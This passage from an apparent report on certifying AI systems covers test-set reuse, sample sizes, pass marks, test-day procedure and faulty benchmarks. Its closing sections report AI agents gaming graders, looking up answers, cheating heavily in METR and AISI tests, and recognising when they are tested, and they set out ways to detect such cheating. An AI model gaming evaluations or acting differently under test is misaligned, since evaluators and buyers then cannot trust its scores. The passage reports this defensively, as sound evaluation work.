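Even so, this is more outside testing than most medical models get. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* reviewed 75 studies of models for sepsis in intensive care. Only 27 reported external validation, and only three had prospective evidence.

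### How a secret test set wears out

A secret test set loses some of its value each time the tester reports a score on it. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a classifier, all truly 95% accurate, and the tester scores each on the same 1,000 cases. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.69 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score should be 95 + 1.87 × 0.69, or about 96.3%. The version that earned it is no better than the others and would probably score near 95% on a new test. The gain is smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same cases.

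Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by comparing their answers, allowed providers to test several variants privately and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before launching its Llama 4 models.

A developer can gain even more by learning from each score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a yes-or-no test that requires no model. The attacker submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and builds a final list from the majority answer to each case. Each kept list agrees with the secret labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random lists are enough to reach about 61% on a set of 4,000 cases. On any other cases, the final list would still be right half the time.

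It is less clear how much ordinary developers overfit in this way. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a competition platform, and found little sign of it. Small test sets are more vulnerable. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) reports that in one competition entry, gains of less than about 0.01 on 103 public images tended to vanish on private ones. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of ARC Prize, another competition, had by 2024 reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 secret tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

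### Limiting what each score gives away

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of submissions. If the developer fixes all k versions before seeing any score, the probability that at least one score on n cases is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the worst-case margin of error is 4.3 points for one version and 5.8 points for any of 20. Testing 20 versions therefore widens the margin fairly little if the developer cannot learn from the scores along the way.

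The formula no longer applies once scores influence later versions. For this reason, according to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), Kaggle shows competitors their scores on one part of the test data and hides their scores on the other part until the competition ends. A certifier can similarly use one set for feedback and another for the single run that counts. Rounding the scores also helps, but only if it is coarse, and rounding to five decimal places, as Kaggle did in 2015, hid almost nothing.

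Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the last one shown by more than a step size η. The tester chooses η, for example 1 percentage point.

1. Compute its error rate on the secret cases.
2. Compare this with the error rate now on display.
3. If the new rate is lower by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it.
4. Otherwise, leave the old figure on display.

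If the displayed error rate is 5%, a version with 4.4% errors leaves it unchanged, and one with 3.8% changes it to 4%. The developer cannot tell whether a small change helped, and so cannot accumulate small advantages as the attacker does. In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Another version of the Ladder sets the step automatically by requiring each improvement to exceed its own standard error. On the photo-quality submissions, this version produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle.

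The Ladder suits competitions with large test sets and many entries better than it suits certification. In the example of the 20 equal versions, if the first has a displayed error rate of 5%, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of the other 19 will score below 4% by luck and change the displayed figure. For 20 submissions and 1,000 cases, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees only that the displayed figure is accurate to within about 30 percentage points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the Ladder needs more test data when one participant has several accounts, so a tester would have to count all of a developer's submissions together.

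*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, a program that sits between the developer and the secret data.

1. The developer works freely with the training data and submits a version.
2. The program scores it on both the training data and the secret data.
3. If the two scores are close, the program confirms this and reveals nothing else.
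4. If they are far apart, the version has overfitted, and the program returns an estimate blurred with random noise.

The noise ensures that no answer depends much on any single secret case. The number of questions that the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the number of secret cases, as long as the developer does not overfit too often. But the method requires training data from the same population as the secret data, which a tester of a language model trained on the web does not usually have.

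Dwork and colleagues' second algorithm is closer to what a certifier needs, because it can return a yes-or-no result, such as whether accuracy reaches a stated level. If the tester reports only "fail" and stops at the first pass, every result before the last is the same, so the developer could have written down every version in advance. Twenty attempts are then statistically no worse than 20 versions fixed beforehand, and the 5.8-point margin applies again. For certification, this simple arrangement seems better than the Ladder, provided the pass mark allows for the number of attempts and the tester replaces the test set when the attempts run out.

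### Inspecting a test that has to stay secret

Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders cannot verify results on FrontierMath, a private benchmark of mathematics problems, and that its owners may give some developers access and not others. The objection is serious for certification because, with private test data, a developer who fails cannot show that the labels were wrong, and a buyer cannot check whether the test cases resemble its own.

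Having outside experts inspect the test set under a confidentiality agreement would help. They can relabel a sample, look for duplicates and check how the tester chose the cases. If a developer disputes a result, the experts can examine the cases its system failed without showing them to the developer. The experts should have no stake in any system under test, and the certificate should report how many labels they checked and how many were wrong. The tester can also publish its method and sample questions, as *AusClinBench* does.

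When the tester retires a test set, it can publish the whole set so that anyone can look for faults and recompute the old scores. Publishing a hash of the set before the first test would let readers confirm that nobody has altered it since. Publication comes too late for a developer who has already lost a sale because of bad labels, so it cannot replace the earlier confidential review. Testers usually cannot publish patients' records, so for many medical test sets that review will be the only inspection.

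## How many test cases are needed and how to set the pass mark

Suppose a developer claims that its system is at least 95% accurate. A certifier tests the system on 1,000 suitable cases that the developer has never seen, and it gets 950 right, which is exactly 95%. This does not establish the claim, because a somewhat less accurate system could easily have scored 950 by luck. How much less accurate it could be depends mainly on the number of cases, so the certifier has to choose that number and the pass mark together.

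### The interval around a score

Let p be the system's accuracy over the whole population of cases. Each test case scores 1 if the system's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Computing a confidence interval for p then takes four steps.

1. A single score has mean p. Its variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).
2. The variances of independent scores add up, so the average of n scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between a test result and the true accuracy.
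3. For large n the average roughly follows a normal distribution, so about 95% of tests give a result within 1.96 standard errors of p.
4. Whenever the result is that close to p, p is equally close to the result. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the result therefore contains the true accuracy in about 95% of tests.

If a system passes 950 of 1,000 test cases, the standard error of its pass rate is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or 0.69 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 93.6% to 96.4%.

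This simple version uses the observed 95% in place of the unknown p, which makes it unreliable near 100%. For 999 right out of 1,000, it gives an upper limit of 100.1%. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in its statistics handbook, describes two better methods. Wilson's method keeps p in the formula for the standard error and solves for the values of p that fit the result, which gives 93.5% to 96.2% here. The exact method uses the probability of each possible count and gives 93.5% to 96.3%. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which a system would have only a 2.5% chance of getting 950 or more right. A true accuracy of 94% is compatible with the result by all three methods.

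A certifier mostly worries that the system is worse than claimed, so it can put the whole 5% risk on that side and use 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. The lower confidence bound on accuracy is then 93.7%, so the upper bound on the error rate is 6.3%, while the claim allows 5%.

### Passing on the estimate or on the bound

The certifier could pass any system that gets at least 950 right. JCGM (2012), guidance from a joint committee of international measurement bodies, calls this rule simple acceptance or "shared risk", because developer and buyer share the consequences of wrong decisions. If a system's true accuracy is close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%, whichever side of the limit it is on.

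The alternative, guarded acceptance, requires the confidence bound to be above the limit as well. With 1,000 cases and a one-sided 5% risk, the system needs at least 962 correct answers to pass.

| True accuracy | Chance of at least 950 right | Chance of at least 962 right |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 54% | 4% |
| 96% | 95% | 41% |
| 97% | over 99% | 94% |

Guarded acceptance protects the buyer but raises the developer's risk of failing with a good system. A system that is truly 96% accurate should pass, but it fails this test more often than not. The developer can reduce that risk by paying for a larger test, whereas a buyer who sees only the certificate can do nothing about a false pass. Guarded acceptance therefore seems the right default for a certificate that states "at least 95%". *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach to certifying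 language models. Its procedure starts from the assumption that the failure rate is at or above the tolerated level and certifies a model only if the data reject that assumption, as TÜV AUSTRIA's revised scheme does.

A developer may prefer the opposite rule, under which a system passes unless its score is significantly below 95%. Under this rule, a smaller test makes it easier for a system with accuracy below 95% to pass. With 100 cases, a system could pass with 91 correct, because a 95% accurate system would get 91 or fewer correct about 6% of the time.

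Simple acceptance can still be reasonable where errors do little harm. JCGM notes that parties who use it usually also limit measurement uncertainty, which here means requiring a minimum number of cases. The certificate should then report that the system scored 95% and give the interval.

### How many cases a claim needs

The probability that a good enough system passes is the power of the test. To plan for it, the developer has to say how good the system probably is, and the certifier has to choose an acceptable chance of failing it. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the formula for a one-sided test:

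n = ((z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

Here p₀ is the highest error rate that the claim allows and p₁ is the system's true error rate. z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% risk of a false pass, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. The pass mark has to be 1.645 standard errors better than p₀, and the system's expected score has to be another 0.842 standard errors better than the pass mark. The formula gives the n at which these two distances add up to the gap between p₀ and p₁.

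To show an accuracy above 95% for a system that is truly 96% accurate, p₀ is 0.05 and p₁ is 0.04:

n = ((1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.196) / 0.01)² ≈ 2,740

The pass mark is then about 95.7%. A correction for the fact that errors come in whole numbers adds another 100 cases. The size of the test depends heavily on how far the system exceeds the claim:

| True accuracy | Cases needed to show more than 95% |
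|---|---|
| 95.5% | about 11,360 |
| 96% | about 2,740 |
| 97% | about 630 |
| 98% | about 250 |

A developer who cannot obtain 2,740 test cases can make a weaker claim. Showing that the same 96%-accurate system is more than 94% accurate takes about 770 cases.

### Rare errors and the rule of three

For claims about rare errors, a tester may hope to see no failures. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

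At 95% confidence, a test with no failures needs 299 cases to support an error rate of at most 1%, and about 30,000 to support one of at most 1 in 10,000. If the plan allows one failure, the 1% claim needs 473 cases, and if it allows two, the claim needs 628.

The 299-case test needs the fewest cases but is very hard to pass. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of completing it without a failure. To have an 80% chance, a system needs a true error rate of about 0.07%.

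The runway detector in an earlier section may fail on at most one approach in 10,000. Durand and colleagues had 3,488 real test images from only nine flights. If each flight supplied one approach, nine successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 28%. Their company's cargo airline made more than 400 flights a week, so even if it recorded every landing, it would need about 75 weeks to collect 30,000 landings.

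They therefore estimate the failure rate largely by simulation. An algorithm chooses simulated conditions, such as the distance to the runway and the angle of descent, and concentrates on those where the detector seems likely to start failing. It fits a model of where failures occur and weights each condition by how often aircraft are expected to encounter it. This needs far fewer trials than random sampling, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the simulator and the fitted model. Durand and colleagues ask applicants to validate the simulator with flight tests.

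Biometric testers face the same problem with false accepts. Their "rule of 30" is to observe at least 30 errors, because the count then has a standard deviation of about √30, or 5.5, and the estimate is within 30% of the true rate with 90% confidence. At a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes about 300,000 independent comparisons. The international standard *Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* describes an alternative method that fits a curve to the highest similarity scores between different people and extrapolates to thresholds that no pair in the test reached. The tester has to check how well the curve fits the observed scores, but this check cannot confirm the extrapolation.

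### Ten photographs of one person

All these numbers apply only if the cases are independent, and ten photographs of one person are not. If a face matcher fails on one of them, perhaps because it handles that face badly, it will probably fail on others. Let r be the correlation between the scores of two photographs of the same person. It is 0 if one result does not help predict the other, and 1 if they always agree.

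If each score has variance σ², the sum of m scores from one person has variance mσ² from the individual scores, plus m(m − 1)rσ² from the pairs. Dividing by mσ², the variance that m independent scores would have, gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

With 3,000 images, ten per person, and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The images are therefore as informative as 3,000 / 1.9, or about 1,580, images of different people. At a score of 95%, the margin of error grows from 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points. If the correlation were 1, the 3,000 images would be only as informative as 300, one per person.

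The effect can be much larger with text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent. Allowing for questions that share a passage raised it to 1.34, about three times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,030 independent questions. The standard error almost doubled on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but rose by only 10% on RACE-H. Because the increase varies so much between tests, a tester has to estimate the correlation from data rather than assume a standard correction.

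When people contribute different numbers of images, or the metric is more complicated than a proportion, the tester can use a bootstrap by person:

1. Draw 300 people at random from the 300 in the test, putting each back before the next draw, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the images of each person drawn, as many times as that person appears, and compute the score.
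3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Use the 5th percentile of these scores as the one-sided 95% lower bound on accuracy.

Drawing whole people rather than single images preserves the correlation between each person's images. Ignoring that correlation would give a bound that is too favourable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to language models by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases.

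The bootstrap is unreliable when errors are very rare. If the test contains no errors, every resample also contains none, so the method would estimate an error rate of exactly zero. The tester can instead use the rule of three, counting people rather than images. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, includes sections on both methods in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

 

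Face matching adds a further difficulty because every comparison involves two photographs and each photograph appears in many comparisons. Fogliato (2023) compared ways of computing confidence intervals for such data and found that only some produced intervals that contained the true error rate about as often as their stated confidence level. When the false reject rate was near zero, intervals from all the bootstraps that resample the data directly contained the true rate too rarely. A certifier should therefore test its method on simulated data with a known error rate before relying on it.

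### Random variation between runs

A generative model can answer the same question differently each time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. One combination averaged 23.9% and ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, so a developer who published only the best run would report a score 2.5 points above the average.

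Repeating the test reduces the variation between runs, but it cannot make up for having too few tasks. For the 23.9% combination, the standard error of a single run is about 1.9 points if the tasks are a random sample. This combines 1.4 points from variation between runs and about 1.3 points from the choice of tasks, added in quadrature. Averaging ten runs lowers the total only to about 1.4 points, at ten times the cost. The tester must also average the ten results for each task before computing the standard error, because results on the same task are not independent.

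More runs help most when the tester wants to detect a change on a fixed set of questions. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about nine runs, and a gain of 1 point about 36. Scores vary most on small tests. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper by the developers of an Arabic language model, reports that almost 90% of its results varied by less than 1 point across three runs, but on a test with 100 questions the average standard deviation was 3.1 points.

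Setting the temperature to zero does not solve the problem. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, scores still varied at that setting, and one model's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. As Miller warns, changing the temperature changes the model's behaviour, so the result would describe a different target of evaluation.

If another language model grades the answers, its mistakes add uncertainty too. Feng and colleagues correct for this by having people label a small sample, from which they estimate how often the judge flags wrong answers (its true positive rate, TPR) and right ones (its false positive rate, FPR). If the tolerated failure rate is α, the judge should flag this share of answers at the limit:

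α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

If the claim tolerates 5% failures, and the judge flags 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, then α′, the share of answers the judge would flag at that failure rate, is 9.25%. The pass mark has to be lower than this to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge. With 1,000 answers labelled by people and 10,000 by the judge, the formula passes a system whose corrected failure rate is below about 3.5%. With the human labels alone, the limit is about 3.8%, so adding the judge's labels makes the test harder to pass. A judge that flags only 0.5% of right answers raises the limit to about 4.3%, so it is worth using.

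The score also depends on the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring such choices made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Adding questions makes the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows around a score that still depends on one judge.

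### Several requirements and subgroups

Most claims contain more than one requirement. Detector D, the invented example from earlier, must flag at least 90% of machine-written texts and at most 2% of human ones. If it has to pass a separate test for each requirement, and each test has a 5% risk of a false pass, the overall risk of a false pass is still at most 5%. This is because a detector that falls short on either requirement would have to pass the test for it by luck.

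Requiring a detector to pass both tests increases the developer's risk of failing. If the detector truly catches 92% of machine-written texts and flags 1% of human ones, 80% power on each requirement takes about 1,300 machine-written and 990 human texts. But the chance of passing both tests is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. With 1,800 and 1,400 texts, it rises to about 83%.

If a system is 96% accurate in each of five groups, showing more than 95% accuracy in every group would take 13,700 cases, or 2,740 per group. A certifier can instead require more than 95% accuracy overall and more than 90% in every group. The 90% requirement takes about 120 cases per group, or nearly 140 with the correction for whole numbers.

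The risk of a false pass grows when a developer can choose which successes to report. If a system falls just short of the requirement in 20 independent groups, and each test has a 5% risk of a false pass, the chance that it passes in at least one group is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for all the comparisons made, including those a user might leave out of the report. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, orders the results from strongest to weakest evidence. With 20 tests, the strongest result must meet a risk level of 0.05/20, the next 0.05/19, and so on, and the procedure stops at the first failure. This keeps the chance of any false pass to at most 5%.

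The library also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. This is useful for research but too lenient for a certificate, because a buyer may belong to a group for which the reported finding is false.

### Fixing the rule before the test

A tester who can change the rule after seeing results can turn a 5% risk of passing a system that should fail into a much larger one. Suppose a system must have no failures in 299 cases to pass. One failure occurs, and the developer persuades the tester to continue to 473 cases, the number required by a plan that allows one failure. A system with a true error rate of 1% then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If a tester checks a growing set of results five times at equal intervals and stops at the first pass, a nominal 5% risk becomes about 13%.

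According to European Accreditation's *Question on Statements of Conformity*, the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025 requires a clearly defined decision rule whenever a customer asks for a pass or fail result. The laboratory must agree the rule with the customer unless the specification already contains it. ILAC, the international association of accreditation bodies, adds in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) that no single rule suits every case. NAAIMES recommends preregistration, in which testers document and approve their experiments before they receive the model.

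NAAIMES also suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of the items to adjust prompts and settings and keeping the rest for the final score. On a benchmark of 500 questions, that leaves 100 to 150 for the final score, which gives a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points at 95% accuracy. For certification, the developer should make these adjustments on its own data, so that every secret case counts towards the result.

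A rule for Detector D could read:

The laboratory runs Detector D 4.1 once on 1,800 machine-written and 1,400 human-written texts, each from a different company. The detector passes if it misses at most 158 machine-written texts and flags at most 19 human-written ones. A text without a verdict counts as an error. The laboratory adds no texts after the run and reports the result whether or not the detector passes.

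### The population behind the interval

A confidence interval describes only the population from which the tester drew the cases. People write or select benchmark questions. Miller treats these questions as random draws from a larger population that is "hypothetical, infinite, unseen", but nobody can check whether the selection was representative.

The choice of population also affects the width of the interval. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, the intervals were wider for performance on all similar questions than for performance on the benchmark's own questions, and some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider set. Keller and colleagues prefer a method that models the difficulty of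 each question, which narrows the intervals but requires more assumptions. For a pass-or-fail decision that a developer may dispute, the simpler average is easier to defend, even if it needs more test cases.

Adding test cases does not correct a biased test. If wrong labels lower a system's score to 92.3%, as in the earlier example, a million cases would only measure that incorrect score to within 0.05 percentage points.

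Testing more patients from the same hospitals also adds little evidence about other hospitals. The study of Epic's updated sepsis model covered 227,091 encounters from only four health systems. For a claim about health systems in general, each system is a cluster, like a person with many photographs. If the correlation within a system were only 0.01, the design effect would make those encounters equivalent to about 400 independent ones for estimating a simple proportion. Adding patients at the same four sites would barely change that number, while adding a fifth site of similar size would raise it to about 500.

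## Running the test and guarding against false passes

The laboratory testing Detector D, the invented text detector, now has a written claim, 3,200 secret texts and a pass mark. It could still pass a bad detector by running the wrong file or miscounting the errors. To prevent this, it can work through the test day in a fixed order:

1. The laboratory receives the program files and installs them on its own computers.
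2. A technician computes the hash of each file and compares it with the hash in the claim. If any of them differ, the test stops.
3. The laboratory disconnects the computers from the internet and closes any remote login, so that the developer can neither change the program nor watch it work.
4. It freezes the settings, including the threshold of 0.80, the versions of all supporting software, and the scoring program.
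5. It runs a few known texts, for which the developer has supplied the detector's exact scores.
6. It loads the secret texts and runs the detector on them once.
7. It saves every output, including error messages, and records a hash of the saved file.
8. The scoring program compares the verdicts with the labels and counts each kind of error.
9. A second person, who has not seen the first count, repeats it from the saved outputs and reads a sample of the texts.

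Testers often don't fix the exact version of the software environment. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examined eight papers that introduced tests for agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. None of the eight gave a hash for its test environment. Several gave a version tag instead, but a tag's owner can later attach it to different software.

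Testers can use the known texts to detect a faulty installation. NAAIMES advises testers to compare a small trial run with published results and investigate any large difference, because a software bug or wrongly formatted prompts can degrade a language model in ways that the overall score may not reveal. As a similar precaution, the research group Epoch AI runs only the 484 of 500 programming tasks in *SWE-bench Verified* that it has validated on its own computers. A tester should also give the scoring program some deliberately wrong answers, because a program that marks everything as correct would pass a check that used only right answers.

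The laboratory also has to decide beforehand how to handle crashes, because dropping them raises the score, just as dropping unanswered cases does. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, examined 50 popular repositories of training and testing software and found none that shows the number of failed or skipped runs next to the score. A fair rule is to repeat a case if the laboratory's own equipment failed, to count it as an error if the system failed, and to report how many times each happened.

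### Who holds the system during the test

In the procedure above, the laboratory holds the system. NIST (2026) uses this arrangement in its AI Technology Evaluation, which it launched in July with three tests and results from a single model. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on data it does not release. NIST's *FAQs* say that it protects both the models and the data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. NIST publishes the results but does not endorse any product, and it warns that performance on these tests may not carry over to new data. This arrangement does not show that the developer sells the same files it submitted. The laboratory may also set up an unfamiliar system badly, and some developers will not hand over their weights.

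If the developer hosts the system, the laboratory sends its questions over the internet, as NIST (2025) did when testing applications in an earlier programme called ARIA. The laboratory cannot compute a hash or cut off the developer's access in this case, and the developer may keep the questions. A developer that recognises the laboratory's account could also give it a better version of the system or more computing power than other customers get. To check for this, the laboratory can send part of the test through an ordinary customer account and compare the scores.

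The developer can also run the test while an observer watches. This may be the only option if the system needs special equipment, such as sensors on a turbine. The observer should bring the cases without the answers, compute the file hashes with their own tool, have the network disconnected, and take the outputs away for scoring. But an observer cannot see everything a computer is doing, and the laboratory cannot reuse the cases because the developer has now seen them.

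Certification works best when the laboratory holds the system. If it can't, an observed run on a disconnected computer seems better than a hosted test, because the observer has at least some evidence of which files ran. A hosted test makes more sense if the buyer will also use the hosted service, since the laboratory can then test what the buyer will receive.

### When the scoring is wrong

Detector D is easy to score because its verdict either matches a text's label or doesn't. But some labels may be wrong, and a developer allowed to dispute errors after the run will naturally challenge only the labels D failed to match, so the corrections can only raise D's score. The second person should therefore also check the labels for a random sample of the verdicts scored as correct, using the same standard as for the disputed ones.

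Programs are harder to score because many different programs can solve the same problem. Testers usually run automated tests, which can reject correct work. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, the set of tasks that Epoch AI uses. Each task gives a model a description of a problem in a real open-source project and the code from before the repair. The model's changes must pass hidden tests, some to check the repair and others to check that nothing else broke. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to select the 500 tasks from 1,699 candidates, after three engineers had independently reviewed each candidate.

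In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One required a function with a specific name that the description did not mention. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and the remaining seven had other faults.

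OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, so a system that did exactly what every description asked might score only about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Faulty tests also favour systems that have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the release that introduced that parameter. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original repairs or details of task descriptions from memory.

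OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken too. OpenAI then withdrew its endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A certifier should expect to find some faults only after a strong system has failed the tasks, and reserve time and money for a second review.

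An audit of failed tasks will find tests that are too strict but miss those that are too lenient. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that project maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests. The paper also reports that a scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on one set of software tasks by 16%, and that overly strict limits on numerical answers understated Claude Opus 4.5's on another by 17%.

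When another language model grades the answers, it may give higher marks to longer answers or text in its own style. The correction described earlier, which uses the judge's rates of flagging right and wrong answers, fails if those rates are different for the system under test than for the answers used to estimate them. Suppose the judge flags 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones in general, but only 70% and 2% for a system that writes in a similar style to its own. If 8% of that system's answers are wrong, the judge flags 7.4% of all its answers, which the correction converts into a failure rate of 2.9%, so the system appears to meet a 5% limit. To prevent this, people have to label a sample of the answers from the system under test without knowing what the judge decided.

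### Passing without doing the task

A scoring program for agents usually checks only the end result, such as whether the tests pass or whether the agent found a hidden string of characters. An agent that can run code or search the web may get that result without doing the task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025), published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, defines cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester implemented it, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement".

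The definition applies even if the model didn't understand that it was breaking a rule. CAISI's *Background* explains that what matters for a measurement is whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent. It also suggests that agents find such shortcuts because of how they are trained. Many models are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards solutions that score well, so a model may have learned to exploit any loopholes in its training tasks.

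Hamin and Edelman distinguish two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer during the test, for example online. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring program without fulfilling the purpose of the task. They searched CAISI's records and found that models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on each of two public benchmarks, and in at least 4.8% of runs on an internal test of exploiting known software flaws. At the higher rate, a model with a true success rate of 91% would score almost 96%.

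Newer models can cheat often enough to make a test almost useless. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

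| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. Counting them as successes gave a figure far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably.

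When certifying a system, the tester should count cheating as failure, because the buyer needs the work done, and should report how many runs failed for cheating. Counting cheating as failure protects the buyer only when the tester detects it, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

Testers can close some loopholes in advance. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends removing files that reveal solutions, protecting the files used in scoring, and stating the rules in the task. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline. This prevents agents from looking up answers but removes a tool they may have in normal use, so the certificate must state that the test was offline. While reviewing its records, CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers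 ran it without, and the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify which was correct.

After the run, somebody has to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps and at agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Large tests need software to select transcripts for review, and the selection can miss relevant cases. In one of the paper's examples, a search for phrases that signal a refusal missed many refusals that were worded differently. CAISI uses several language models as reviewers and gives them the intended solution, which makes them better at recognising an unintended one.

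Checking a random sample of successes can put an upper bound on how much cheating remains. By the rule of three, if a reviewer reads 299 randomly chosen successes and finds no cheating, the tester can be 95% confident that cheating accounts for less than 1% of all successes. This covers only cheating that the reviewer would recognise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability tests. It reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results, and acknowledges that this claim has limits. All five models in one AISI study tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

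Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs of this recognition on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations. A certificate may therefore describe how a system behaves when it detects a test, so test cases should resemble ordinary use as closely as possible.

### Records that let others score the run again

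A third party can check a score without repeating the test if the tester has kept the right records. Masters and colleagues propose a standard format for agents, the rollout card. A rollout is one attempt at one task. The card contains:

- the record of every rollout, with the task, the environment, the agent's actions, the tools' responses, the files it produced, the timing, and any failure
- the reporting rules, meaning the exact procedures, with their versions, that turned these records into scores
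- a "drops manifest" for each score, which lists the data that the calculation used and what it filtered out or ignored
- a statement of what the tester withheld from publication, and why

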